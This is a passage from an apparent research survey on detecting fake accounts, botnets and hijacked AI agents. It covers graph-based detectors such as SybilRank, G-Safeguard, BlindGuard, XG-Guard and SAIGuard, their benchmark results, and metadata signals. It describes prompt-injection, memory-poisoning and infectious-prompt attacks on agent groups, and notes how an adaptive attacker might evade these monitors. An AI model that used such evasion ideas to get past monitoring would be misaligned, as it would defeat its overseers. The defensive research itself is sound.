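Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. Tuenti had 14 full-time employees reviewing accounts that users had reported, but only about 5% of those accounts were fake. The researchers divided the network into communities and had people check a few accounts in each to choose where trust should start. Otherwise, honest users in a remote community might have received too little trust.

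They then checked samples from the bottom of the ranking. Almost all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Cao and colleagues estimated that staff could find about 180,000 fakes in 570 hours, compared with 10,300 hours if they relied on user reports.

This is good evidence from fake accounts on a real network, but it measures only precision. Tuenti did not let the researchers publish its total number of fake accounts, so the detection rate is unknown. Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then to 10%. Cao and colleagues attribute this to fakes that had befriended many real users.

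Tuenti was also a favourable place to test the method because new members needed an invitation, so every fake began with a link to whoever had invited it, often another fake. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) studied fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network. By contrast, 70% of the fakes detected there had no links to other fakes, according to Cao and colleagues.

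SybilRank can't reliably separate such accounts from honest ones. If all of a fake's contacts are honest, the fake receives a share of trust from each of them, just as an honest account would. SybilRank then divides that trust by the fake's degree, which gives it about the same score as its contacts.

### Attempts to repair the assumption

*SybilFence* (Cao and Yang, 2013) notes that fake accounts can escape methods like SybilRank by collecting links to real users, and proposes using negative feedback from users as well. *Friend or Faux* (2020) takes a similar approach on Facebook, using people's responses to an account's friend requests. It reports an AUROC above 0.9 for new accounts that had sent only a few requests.

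The Íntegro method predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and gives their links less weight, so that less trust passes through them. The predictions only need to be better than random. Boshmaf (2016) reports that Íntegro achieved up to ten times SybilRank's precision at Tuenti.

All three methods add information that a plain list of links doesn't contain. In agent networks, the closest equivalent to a rejected friend request is a message that gets no reply. But a missing reply means little on a platform like Moltbook, where agents ignore most posts, or in a one-way workflow, where agents aren't supposed to reply.

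*More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (2025) points out that many real networks lack the clear separation between fake and honest accounts that these algorithms need. Because real data are scarce, researchers often test the algorithms on synthetic networks with this separation built in, so good results there are weak evidence that the algorithms work on real networks.

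### Newer detectors and accounts run by language models

Language models make fake accounts harder to identify by their writing. *CSC* (2026) argues that an account's connections still reveal automation when fluent text hides it. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that graph-based methods outperform those that ignore the graph.

But attackers can imitate connections too. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) simulated accounts that were run by language models and had realistic social networks. Detectors that use graph structure performed much worse on these accounts than on older datasets. Graph structure is therefore most useful when attackers imitate people's writing but not their relationships.

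Botnet detection has moved away from using links alone. *GESR* (2026) explains that attackers now hide command channels by encrypting them, imitating ordinary protocols and sending little traffic. Defenders commonly respond by building a graph from traffic logs and attaching traffic details to each link. Studies listed in *A Quantitative Analysis of Graph Representation Strategies for Cyber Attack Detection* (2026) also show a shift from hand-picked features to graph neural networks.

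In some newer graphs, each node is a traffic record and links join similar records, so the graph doesn't show who contacted whom. *How the Graph Construction Technique Shapes Performance in IoT Botnet Detection* (2026) describes graphs of this kind. A detector that works well on such a graph may be recognising unusual traffic rather than an unusual pattern of contacts. High accuracy in a recent "graph-based" study therefore doesn't necessarily show that contact records are enough for detection.

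BotGrep's published results come from synthetic botnets and traffic recorded in 2009. It might still work on current traffic, but these results are a poor basis for predicting how well.

### Coordinated agents on Moltbook

*MoltGraph* applies this kind of analysis to AI agents. It covers Moltbook from January 28 to February 26, 2026, and contains 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments. Its graph has separate nodes for agents, posts, comments and communities, and most of its links are timestamped. It also records, usually about twice a day, which posts appeared in the platform's feeds.

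By default, *MoltGraph* counts a coordination episode when at least five agents comment on or upvote the same post or comment within ten minutes. It then builds a second graph that links every pair of agents in the same episode. Each shared episode adds log(1 + the number of agents in the episode) to the weight of the link.

The formula still gives large episodes a great deal of weight, although it is meant to limit their effect. An episode with 100 agents creates 4,950 links, each with about 2.6 times the weight of a link from an episode with five agents. One popular post could therefore shape the graph more than dozens of small groups that repeatedly act together.

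The top 1% of agents account for 29% of all engagement. In the coordination graph, the top 1% hold 12% of all links but 46% of betweenness. Part of this concentration comes from the people who run the platform. *MoltGraph* links 2,328 agents to the X account of Moltbook's creator, who made many of them for maintenance and testing. These 2,328 agents include the ten whose posts attracted the most discussion, one of which is eudaemon_0.

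Under the default definition, *MoltGraph* found 5,479 episodes on posts, averaging about nine agents each. Posts with an episode received about six times as much engagement in their first five days as similar posts without one, and appeared in feeds about 3.4 times as often. Excluding accounts linked to the platform lowered these ratios to about 4.7 and 2.0.

Comparing engagement is partly circular, because a post needs a burst of engagement to qualify as coordinated. The difference in feed appearances is more informative, but a good post might get a burst of comments and appear in the feed without any coordination.

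Some of the reported figures also conflict. *MoltGraph* reports that episodes last 4 minutes on average and that 98.33% last less than a day. If the other 1.67% lasted a day or more, they alone would bring the average to at least 24 minutes. The 98.33% may instead be the share of episodes that occurred within a day of the post's creation.

Ordinary crowds can easily meet the definition of coordination. Suppose 1,000 agents each check the feed every half hour, at different times, and 2% of these checks lead to a comment on the top post. That post would receive almost seven comments every ten minutes, even if all the agents acted independently.

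*MoltGraph* offers provisional labels for future work, but it does not train or test a detector, so it reports no detection rate or false positive rate. It labels a post suspicious if the platform marked it as spam and it attracted a burst of activity, and an agent suspicious if it repeatedly took part in such bursts. Nobody has checked these labels by hand, and an agent without one isn't necessarily harmless. A detector trained on them would partly learn to reproduce the decisions of Moltbook's spam filter.

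Li used a more convincing test on the four accounts that wrote about a third of all comments in his sample. He measured the time between their comments on 877 posts where at least two of them had commented. The gaps should vary widely if the accounts are independent and cluster around a particular length if they run on one script. Unlike a rule of five agents in ten minutes, this test compares the accounts with how independent accounts would behave.

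### Why a hijacked agent is different

A hijacked agent already has the contacts it needs, whereas a fake account has to build its contacts from nothing and a bot needs links to other bots. Suppose all seven agents in the SybilRank example are honest, and an attacker then takes over B with a prompt injection. B keeps its links to A and C, so its score is still 3.5, the highest in the network, and SybilRank would rank it as the least suspicious agent.

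The infection can also spread without changing the graph, as in OpenAI's email example. BotGrep would then find nothing new, because the attack uses the links that the operator created.

Botnet designers face a trade-off between avoiding detection and staying connected. Nagaraja and colleagues tested LEET-Chord, a design meant to be harder to detect, and found that it lost far more of its connections than a standard design when bots went offline. Someone who hijacks agents doesn't face this trade-off, because the agents' operator already maintains a network that is inconspicuous and often reliable.

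BotGrep also has trouble with the structure of agent groups, because it works only when the background network mixes more slowly than the botnet. In a complete network, where every agent is connected to every other, a random walk is almost equally likely to be at any agent after one step, so a botnet couldn't stand out by mixing faster. Nagaraja and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they tested BotGrep on 2,000-node graphs from the dense core of Abilene. It missed up to 7% of the bots, and its false positive rate rose to between 0.8% and 0.9%. Many agent groups are just as dense as those graphs and far smaller.

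SybilRank is a better fit for fake agents on an open platform, such as the duplicate accounts on Moltbook, but an analyst would still have to choose carefully which links to count. Anyone can comment on a popular agent's post, so a one-way comment isn't evidence that the popular agent trusts the commenter. Counting only mutual links would help, but some agents reply to almost anyone, so a fake could easily collect mutual links from them.

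The botnet analogy works best when compromised agents have to make new connections. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, infected assistants all send documents to the attacker's server, much as bots in early botnets contacted a central server. A graph that includes outside addresses would show a new star around the attacker's server. Ordinary services also produce stars, so the operator would need to know which destinations are legitimate. That knowledge wouldn't have been enough in the Hugging Face incident, because the agents communicated through a package repository they were allowed to use.

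## Graph neural networks that flag compromised agents

An attacker who hijacks an agent also gets its contacts, so the agent's links may look normal. Detectors designed for AI agents therefore usually analyse what the agents write as well as whom they write to. Most use a graph neural network in which each agent's starting value is a summary of its messages, whereas the botnet detector described earlier gave every computer the same starting value.

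### From messages to a suspicion score

Most of the detectors work in five steps:

1. Convert each agent's messages into a vector, a list of numbers that represents their meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. Attach the vector to the agent's node in the interaction network.
3. Update each agent's vector using the vectors of its neighbours. Researchers call this message passing, though it happens inside the detector and no agent sends anything.
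4. Calculate a suspicion score from each updated vector.
5. Cut the links of agents that score above a cut-off.

Suppose that C is compromised in the seven-agent example, and that vectors have only two numbers. C's messages give the vector (0, 1) and every other agent's give (1, 0). In a simple version of message passing, an agent's new vector is half its own plus half the average of its neighbours':

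h′(i) = ½ h(i) + ½ × average of h(j) over the neighbours j of i

C's neighbours all have (1, 0), so C's new vector is (0.5, 0.5). A's neighbours are B, with (1, 0), and C, with (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which makes A's new vector (0.75, 0.25). The detector then turns the second number, h₂, into a score between 0 and 1:

score(i) = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 8 h₂(i)))

The 3 and the 8 are invented here. A real detector learns such values in training.

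| Agent | Starting vector | After one step | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | (0, 1) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.73 |
| **A, B, D** | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.27 |
| **E, F, G** | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.05 |

With a cut-off of 0.6, the detector flags only C. Without message passing, C would have scored 0.99 and all the others 0.05, so the neighbours' vectors only reduced the difference. A second step brings the scores even closer, to 0.50 for C and 0.38 for A and B.

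Neighbours' vectors help when a message is suspicious only in context. For example, an agent's recommended answer may be suspicious if all its neighbours read the same evidence and recommend a different one. To make that comparison, a detector has to keep some record of the agent's own vector instead of just averaging it with its neighbours' vectors.

Detection in this example also depends heavily on the text of the messages. If C's messages had the same vector as everyone else's, averaging would leave every agent at (1, 0), however the agents were linked. A detector that added up the neighbours' vectors could at least distinguish agents by how many neighbours they have.

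### G-Safeguard: learning from labelled attacks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, trained a detector on conversations in which they knew which agents were compromised. They generated networks with 20% to 100% of the possible links and gave the agents questions from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school maths). They instructed some agents to spread false information to the others. The researchers could easily label the compromised agents because they had chosen them, whereas an operator would first have to find some real ones.

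They also tested a tool attack and a memory attack. The tool attack used malicious instructions from InjecAgent, a collection of prompt injections that reach agents through their tools. The memory attack placed false information in an agent's memory, and the agent then passed it on as fact.

G-Safeguard gives each agent a vector that summarises everything it has written so far, and also gives each link a vector that summarises the messages sent along it. The detector can therefore take into account whether an agent tells one neighbour something different from what it tells the others. After each round of conversation, it estimates the probability that each agent is compromised and cuts the outgoing links of those it flags, so they can still read messages but can't send any.

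The training conversations came from agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues then tested the detector on five models, all now old, in chains, trees, stars and random networks. The table gives some of the attack success rates after three rounds, without and with G-Safeguard:

| Topology | False answers, GPT-4o-mini | False answers, DeepSeek-V3 | Tool attack, GPT-4o-mini | Tool attack, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
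|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 45.9% → 27.5% | 55.2% → 31.3% | 36.5% → 3.0% | 20.8% → 29.2% |
| Tree | 45.3% → 31.9% | 63.4% → 28.8% | 47.5% → 4.2% | 25.9% → 29.3% |
| Star | 48.8% → 29.1% | 74.4% → 29.1% | 40.2% → 3.6% | 16.7% → 25.0% |
| Random | 54.2% → 29.4% | 76.3% → 32.2% | 26.2% → 3.3% | 17.5% → 24.2% |

The columns on false answers use CommonsenseQA. The rates there stay near 30% even with the defence because Wang and colleagues counted every agent that behaved maliciously or gave a wrong answer, including those that made an ordinary mistake. About 29% of GPT-4o-mini agents already met this definition before exchanging any messages. G-Safeguard therefore stopped almost all of the spread in this test, even though the rate only fell from 46% to 28%.

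G-Safeguard clearly failed against the tool attack when the agents used Claude 3.5 Haiku. Attack success was higher with the defence than without it in all four topologies, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The detector was trained on GPT-4o-mini's conversations and may have cut off the wrong agents. The defence made results worse in eight of the 100 combinations of attack, model and topology, and six of those eight were tool attacks.

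G-Safeguard also worked in larger groups without retraining. After training on groups of eight, it reduced attack success from 26% to zero with 20 agents, from 51% to 12% with 65, and from 23% to 2% with 80. These figures don't show how many healthy agents lost their links.

Any detector that reads what agents have already sent may flag an attacker only after the attacker has compromised other agents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in G-Safeguard. Cutting the attacker's links prevents further spread but doesn't repair the damage.

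### BlindGuard: learning from normal conversations

A detector trained on labelled attacks may miss new ones. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training G-Safeguard on agents told to spread false answers and then using it against a memory attack. G-Safeguard's AUROC was 0.60 to 0.64, depending on the topology, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 when it was trained on the memory attack itself.

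Their own detector, BlindGuard, trains only on conversations without attackers. It describes each agent with three vectors: the agent's own, an average of its neighbours', and the average of the whole group's. To create something to detect, it picks some agents at random and adds noise to their vectors:

x̃ = x + α‖x‖u

Here x is the original vector, ‖x‖ is its length, u is a random direction and α sets the amount of noise. If the vector has length 5 and α is 0.5, the noise moves it by 2.5 in a random direction. In training, BlindGuard learns to give normal agents similar representations and to separate these from the representations of altered agents.

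It then scores real agents by how little they resemble the rest of the group:

anomaly(i) = −(1/n) Σⱼ similarity(i, j)

By this definition, an agent is anomalous if it differs from the average agent. This works as long as most agents are healthy. Suppose there are five healthy agents and three attackers, and each agent has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.9 to others on its own side and 0.3 to those on the other side. The average similarity is 0.69 for a healthy agent and 0.54 for an attacker, so the attackers stand out.

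Now suppose the attackers convince two of the healthy agents. The five agents on the attackers' side have an average of 0.69, and the three remaining healthy agents have 0.54. Miao and colleagues set BlindGuard to flag the three most anomalous agents in each group, so it would cut off the three that were still right. Early detection is therefore essential, especially since BlindGuard cuts links in both directions.

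BlindGuard did better than G-Safeguard against the unfamiliar memory attack, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79, but worse on attacks that G-Safeguard had trained on. An operator who expects a particular attack and can simulate it well would therefore do better with labelled examples, while BlindGuard is more useful against attacks that nobody has thought to simulate.

### Adding word-level cues

Both detectors compress an agent's whole response into one vector, which can hide a short malicious instruction in a long, otherwise ordinary message. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with XG-Guard, which also makes a vector for each token (a word or part of a word).

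XG-Guard averages the representations of all agents in a conversation to get its theme. An agent is anomalous if its text is far from that theme. The detector calculates one distance for the agent's whole response and another for its tokens, then combines them:

anomaly = response score + covariance × token score

The covariance measures whether the two scores tend to rise and fall together. If they rank agents in opposite orders, the covariance is negative and reverses the token score. This prevents a few extreme words from pulling the theme towards the attackers and making the healthy agents look unusual.

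Like BlindGuard, XG-Guard trains without attack examples. It learns to match each agent with the theme of its own conversation rather than the themes of other conversations. Pairing an agent with another conversation's theme seems to imitate an attack more realistically than random noise does, since a hijacked agent often starts pursuing a different goal from the group's.

Pan and colleagues compared all three detectors in groups running on GPT-4o-mini, under the same attacks and topologies. The table shows their results averaged over chains, trees, stars and random networks. Each detector's column gives its AUROC, followed by the attack success rate after three rounds.

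| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, CommonsenseQA | 40% | 1.00, 19% | 0.78, 24% | 0.90, 23% |
| False answers, MMLU | 37% | 0.99, 18% | 0.83, 22% | 0.93, 21% |
| False answers, GSM8K | 15% | 0.99, 8% | 0.67, 12% | 0.98, 10% |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 41% | 0.99, 7% | 0.86, 15% | 0.99, 7% |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 22% | 0.99, 5% | 0.81, 11% | 0.99, 4% |
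| Memory attack, CommonsenseQA | 25% | 0.96, 5% | 0.74, 14% | 0.94, 2% |

XG-Guard nearly matches G-Safeguard without labels, and it detects attackers much better than BlindGuard. The gap in attack success is often smaller than the gap in AUROC. On CommonsenseQA, for instance, raising AUROC from 0.78 to 1.0 lowers attack success by only about five points, probably because many of the remaining errors are ordinary mistakes.

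The tokens account for much of this improvement. When Pan and colleagues removed them, the AUROC for the tool attack in trees fell from 0.996 to 0.91. When they kept the tokens but averaged the token and whole-response scores, the AUROC fell to 0.48, which is no better than guessing. So the tokens help only if the detector combines the two scores carefully.

XG-Guard can also highlight the words that contributed most to an agent's score, which would help a person decide whether an alarm is justified. Highlighted phrases in the published examples include "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details". Sometimes it highlights punctuation instead, because a comma's vector also reflects the words around it.

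Using a bad detector can be worse than having no defence. Pan and colleagues also tested three general-purpose detectors for unusual nodes, DOMINANT, PREM and TAM. Under the memory attack on CommonsenseQA, with agents connected in chains, 21% of agents ended up giving wrong answers without a defence. That share rose to between 38% and 42% when one of these detectors decided which agents to cut off.

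### Changes over time and simulated messages

Zhou, Wang and Yang's *GUARDIAN* (2025) represents each agent as a separate node in every round of conversation and links the messages of one round to the responses in the next. The detector compresses this history into a small set of numbers, then uses one part to reconstruct the current round's text vectors from them and another to reconstruct its links. Agents whose text or links are harder to reconstruct get higher anomaly scores, and GUARDIAN removes the agent with the highest score before the next round.

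GUARDIAN trains on the conversation as it unfolds, so it needs no labelled attacks and can adapt to a new task. But it could also adapt to an attacker that changes its behaviour slowly, because each small change becomes part of the history the detector treats as normal. Unlike BlindGuard and XG-Guard, GUARDIAN explicitly looks for unusual links. This should help most when agents choose their own contacts, because if an operator fixes the links in advance, a hijacked agent's links are as predictable as any other agent's.

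GUARDIAN reacts to what agents have already written. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a message before it reaches the recipient. SAIGuard adds the message's vector to the recipient's node in a copy of the network, then runs several steps of message passing to estimate how the message would affect every agent. It then tries to reconstruct the resulting state with a model trained on normal conversations. If the reconstruction error is too large for any agent or for the group as a whole, SAIGuard blocks the message or asks the sender to rewrite it. The simulation uses only vectors, so no agent has to respond to the message.

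To decide what is too large, SAIGuard uses errors from normal conversations:

cut-off = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD is the median distance from the median. If the normal errors are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the median is 2, the MAD is 1 and the cut-off is about 6.4. Unlike a rule that always flags three agents, this cut-off lets SAIGuard flag none when nothing is wrong.

Shi and colleagues justify the simulation with a pilot test of six agents. A tool attack changed each agent's state by at most 3% but changed the group's state by 52%, which they interpret as the attack growing as it spreads. But if the group's state is a sum or average of the agents' states, the difference can be this large only if the agents' normal state vectors almost cancel out. The 52% may therefore reflect how the researchers measured the group more than how far the attack spread.

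In their main test, Shi and colleagues used eight GPT-4o-mini agents and three attacks per group. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the same four topologies:

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, GSM8K | 19% | 9% | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 54% | 18% | 28% | 18% | 10% |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 51% | 40% | 40% | 39% | 3% |
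| Altered messages, MMLU | 14% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0% |

SAIGuard's advantage is largest for the memory attack, where it also kept 94% of the group's answers correct, against 78% for XG-Guard. Part of this advantage probably comes from acting earlier rather than detecting better, because the other defences cut off agents only after they have responded. This lets some damage through and loses any useful work those agents would have done.

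These results also show why it's risky to compare figures from different papers. In the test by Pan and colleagues, XG-Guard reduced the success of the PoisonRAG attack from 22% to 4%. In these results, with the same model, attack and topologies, XG-Guard reduced it from 51% to 39%. The attack may have been stronger, or the researchers may have measured success differently. Even papers with similar methods can disagree. Under the memory attack on CommonsenseQA in chains, TAM left attack success at 13% in the BlindGuard paper and 38% in the XG-Guard paper.

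### Working backwards from the final answer

All the detectors described so far compare what agents write. *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead looks at how others respond to each agent, without training a neural network. A separate language model labels each message 1 if the recipient's next response supports it, −1 if the response contradicts it, and 0 if the message made little difference. The result is a signed graph, one whose links can be positive or negative.

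In the last round, an agent scores 1 if its answer matches the group's final answer and −1 otherwise. The method then works backwards, one round at a time:

score(i) = (1/k) Σⱼ g(i, j) × score(j)

Here k is the number of agents that agent i wrote to, and g(i, j) is the label of agent i's message to agent j. An agent's total is its average score over all rounds. The method flags an agent if its total differs from the other agents' totals by at least 1.5 on average.

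Suppose five agents all write to one another in a first round and give their answers in a second. One is an attacker, and none of the others believe it. The four healthy agents match the final answer, so each scores 1 in the second round, and the attacker scores −1. In the first round, the attacker scores −1 again because all four recipients contradict it. Each healthy agent wrote to three others that agreed with it and to the attacker, which disagreed. The attacker's disagreement also counts in the healthy agent's favour, because −1 × −1 is 1, so each healthy agent scores 1. The attacker's total of −1 differs from theirs by 2, and the method flags it.

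Under these assumptions, the method catches an attacker that fails but misses one that convinces everyone after the first round. In that case, all five agents match the final answer in the second round and score 1. In the first round, the attacker scores 1 because everyone adopted its view, while the others score −1 because everyone abandoned theirs. The overall scores are 1 for the attacker and 0 for the others. The difference of 1 is below the cut-off, and it would be even smaller in a longer conversation.

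In practice, most attacks fall between these extremes. Wu and colleagues tested groups of five agents, with and without two evaluators, all running on GPT-4o and answering MMLU questions. Their signed-graph method identified attackers with 91% accuracy in groups without evaluators and 93% in groups with them, compared with 87% and 89% for G-Safeguard. In groups without evaluators, the attack lowered the accuracy of the group's answers from 89% to 76%. The signed-graph method restored it to 86% and G-Safeguard to 85%, but the test used only 100 questions in each of five subjects, too few to rank the methods on a difference that small.

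The method needs no training data, but it takes a lot of computation. When all agents write to one another, the separate language model has to label 20 messages per round for five agents and 2,450 for 50. According to *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation*, a later version of the work, the method identifies the compromised agent after the discussion ends. That makes it better suited to investigating an attack, or to correcting an answer before anyone uses it, than to stopping a leak of private data.

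### Tests under common conditions

Results vary so much between papers that researchers need a shared test. *GAMMAF* (Mateo-Torrejón and Sánchez-Macián, 2026) provides an open-source platform for this. It simulates debates between agents, inserts attackers and stores the conversations as graphs with text attached. Researchers can train detectors on these graphs and compare their performance under the same conditions.

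Using a shared test removes differences in set-up, but the results still depend on the assumptions built into the simulator. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that GAMMAF defines its correct labels by where it inserted attackers, and that one of its measures of attack success counts wrong answers unrelated to any attack. A good score on GAMMAF therefore shows that a detector can find planted debaters, which is a narrower task than finding any agent that has gone wrong.

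*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detection methods on errors that agents made on their own. The agents solved puzzles modelled on escape rooms, where each step has a known correct answer, so the researchers could label every error automatically. The five models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, which are much newer than the models in most of the attack studies. About 20% of the 17,180 actions in the test were errors.

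The methods relied heavily on labelled examples, their performance varied from model to model, and they handled subtle errors poorly. A detector like BlindGuard, designed to find agents that argue for a different position from the group, could easily miss such errors because an arithmetic slip may barely change a message's vector.

Ma and colleagues also found that errors that caused other errors were among the hardest to detect. This is a concern when tracing an outbreak, because the most valuable agent to find is the one where it began. However, they studied accidental errors, and an agent that actively spreads a malicious instruction may be easier to spot.

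### Assumptions behind the good scores

Most of the attack studies use small groups with a known number of attackers. Miao and colleagues compromised three agents and had the detector flag exactly three, so each time it missed an attacker, it cut off a healthy agent instead. With no attackers, the same rule would have cut off three healthy agents, and with six, it would have missed at least three.

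Attackers are also very common in these groups, which inflates precision. The example detector from the start had 27% precision when one agent in 50 was compromised, but it would have 92% precision in a group of eight with three attackers.

The number of test groups may be small too. Most of the attack success rates reported for BlindGuard and XG-Guard are multiples of 1/300, which would fit 60 groups with five healthy agents each. A gap of two percentage points between detectors would then be a difference of six agents.

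The simulated attacks are fairly easy to recognise. In most of the tests, a compromised agent argues for a wrong answer while healthy agents work on the same question, so its text differs from theirs. BlindGuard's comparison with the group average would make much less sense in a company where one agent writes code, another answers customers and a third checks invoices, because their texts always differ. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) reproduced G-Safeguard for a system of agents that represent users and products, and had to redesign how G-Safeguard builds the graph.

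None of the tests described here involved an attacker that had studied the detector. Such an attacker could try many wordings and send the one whose vector is closest to the group's theme. It could also leave its agent's normal work unchanged and add a short instruction. XG-Guard's token scores are meant to catch this, but how well they would work against deliberate evasion is unknown.

### How much the links contribute

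All the neural detectors above start with vectors made from message text, so a high score doesn't necessarily come from the pattern of links. None of them can run as designed on metadata alone.

Miao and colleagues found that BlindGuard did significantly worse when they removed either its neighbour average or its group average, and worst when they removed both. The group average is the same for every agent and doesn't depend on the links, and although the neighbour average does, the information it adds still comes from text. The experiment therefore shows that it helps to compare an agent's text with other agents' text, but gives less evidence about whether it matters which agents are linked.

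Shi and colleagues tested SAIGuard without the component that simulates how a message spreads through the network. The system's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, fell from 98.7% to 96.0%, so the simulation made a modest contribution.

The signed-graph method depends more on the links, because the same labels would produce different scores if attached to different pairs of agents. But it also has to read every message to produce those labels.

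Researchers can measure how much graph structure contributes to detection by removing the text. For example, *Skynet* (2026) removed text and length cues from the graph detectors it used for comparison. Researchers can also keep the text and shuffle the links. If a detector scores just as well with shuffled links, it has learned to recognise suspicious messages and the graph has added nothing.

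## How much can be detected without reading the messages

Message metadata can reveal a hijacked agent only if the hijack changes whom the agent writes to, when, how often or how much. Some attacks change these a great deal, and others don't change them at all.

### Attacks that leave the graph unchanged

Suppose an attacker takes over C in the seven-agent example and makes it put a false figure in the summary it sends D every hour. C still writes to A, B and D at the usual times, and its messages have the usual length. The metadata record is the same as it would have been without the attack, so no score calculated from it, including betweenness and the output of a neural network, can reveal the attack.

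The links alone also can't distinguish between agents in identical positions. If C swaps places with E, A with F and B with G, the list of links stays the same, so any score based only on the links must be equal for C and E. A detector that uses such a score and flags C must also flag E, even if E is healthy. Message counts might separate them, for example if C has always sent more than E, but a difference that existed before the attack isn't evidence of it.

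What structure can provide is an estimate of prior risk. C has three contacts that could pass it an infectious prompt and A has two, so an operator might put the risk at 3% for C and 2% for A. To go beyond such estimates, the operator needs an observation that is more likely from a compromised agent than from a healthy one:

odds after = odds before × P(observation if compromised) / P(observation if healthy)

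If a hijack never changes the record, this ratio is 1 and C's risk stays at 3%. Suppose half of all hijacked agents contact a stranger on a given day, compared with 1% of healthy ones. If C contacts a stranger, the ratio is 50 and its risk rises to about 61%. If C doesn't, its risk falls to about 1.5%. A record with nothing unusual in it is therefore somewhat reassuring, but only if attacks often leave traces.

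### Changes that leave a trace

Five kinds of change are visible in metadata, and each also has ordinary causes:

| Change | Possible attack | Ordinary cause |
|---|---|---|
| New contacts | An agent sends documents to the attacker's server | A new project or tool |
| Burst of messages | An agent sends an infectious prompt to everyone it knows | A backlog after an outage |
| Altered rhythm | An attacker gives instructions at odd hours | A request from the user |
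| Unusual volume | An agent sends out stolen files | A long report |
| Synchronised activity | Several agents obey one command | Several agents run on the same schedule |

An operator should usually compare an agent with its own past behavior, because normal activity varies widely between roles. Forty messages in an hour may be normal for a planner but highly unusual for an invoice checker.

Volume could also help trace an infectious prompt. If agents copy the prompt word for word, it adds about the same number of bytes to every message that carries it. One message 2,000 bytes longer than usual means little, but the same increase in one agent after another would be suspicious. Encryption might not hide this, since Dangol found that the size of an encrypted message closely follows the size of its text. The signal would be weaker if agents reworded the prompt.

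### Posting rhythm on Moltbook

Li used timing to separate Moltbook agents that ran by themselves from those that people were prompting. Most of the agents used the OpenClaw framework, which wakes an agent on a regular schedule, called a heartbeat, typically every four hours or more. A person can prompt an agent at any time. He therefore measured how irregular each agent's posting was, using the coefficient of variation:

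CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours between posts has an average gap of 4 hours, a standard deviation of 0.71 and a CoV of 0.18. Li counted agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. Another 46,094 agents, or 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

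Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, argues that regular timing is strong evidence of automation but that irregular timing doesn't prove human control. An agent may post off schedule because another agent mentioned it, or post late because it hit a rate limit and had to retry. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports irregular timing among its own agents on Moltbook, which were supposed to wake every 20 minutes. The researchers had to restart some sessions by hand, occasionally at a different frequency.

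Arithmetic supports Lewis's point. A heartbeat makes an agent check the platform, but the agent may decide not to post. If it posts at random on a fraction p of its heartbeats, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half its heartbeats has an ambiguous CoV of 0.71, and the CoV falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three quarters of them.

An outage can distort the score even more. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap while the platform is down. Over 11 gaps, including the long one, its CoV is about 1.5, so a perfectly regular agent counts as human-influenced. Li reports that Moltbook was shut down for 44 hours in the middle of his data. He described the calculation in an earlier version of the study without mentioning a correction for this. The true share of human-influenced agents could therefore be well below 54.8%.

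Li uses the same shutdown to validate the method, because owners had to log their agents in again before they could post. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. He concludes that agents under human influence returned first. But the 36.9% matches the earlier version of the study, which used fewer posts per agent and a shorter period. The overall share in the later version is 54.8%. The later version also contains a conflicting account, in which agents with regular timing returned first and made up 47.9% of those active in the days after the restart.

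The earlier version of Li's paper reported that agents with irregular timing used more promotional language and more often had owners with no followers on X. In the later version, which had more data, neither the content measures nor the owners' characteristics were significantly associated with timing. Li didn't know the true status of any agent, so nobody can calculate the method's detection rate or false positive rate.

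His timing test on the four most active commenters, described earlier, gives stronger evidence. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, although they took an average of about 12 minutes to respond to a post. Nearly all their comments came on a single day, February 5. This metadata revealed more than the content did, because their wording was more varied than a typical agent's and a filter for repetitive text might well have missed them.

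These results apply only indirectly to hijacked agents. An attacker who sends an agent instructions in real time could make its posting less regular. But if the agent picks up an infectious prompt during one heartbeat and passes it on at the next, its posting stays as regular as before.

### Recognising a task from its traffic

Dangol tested the metadata classifier on 270 runs of real agents, covering nine types of task. Each type had three versions that used different combinations of agents. The classifier identified the task type correctly 67% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. It was right 37% of the time when given only the first 30% of a run, and reached its full accuracy by 40% of the run.

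In a separate test with six types of task, where guessing would be right 17% of the time, Dangol gave the classifier one kind of metadata at a time:

| Metadata available | Tasks identified correctly |
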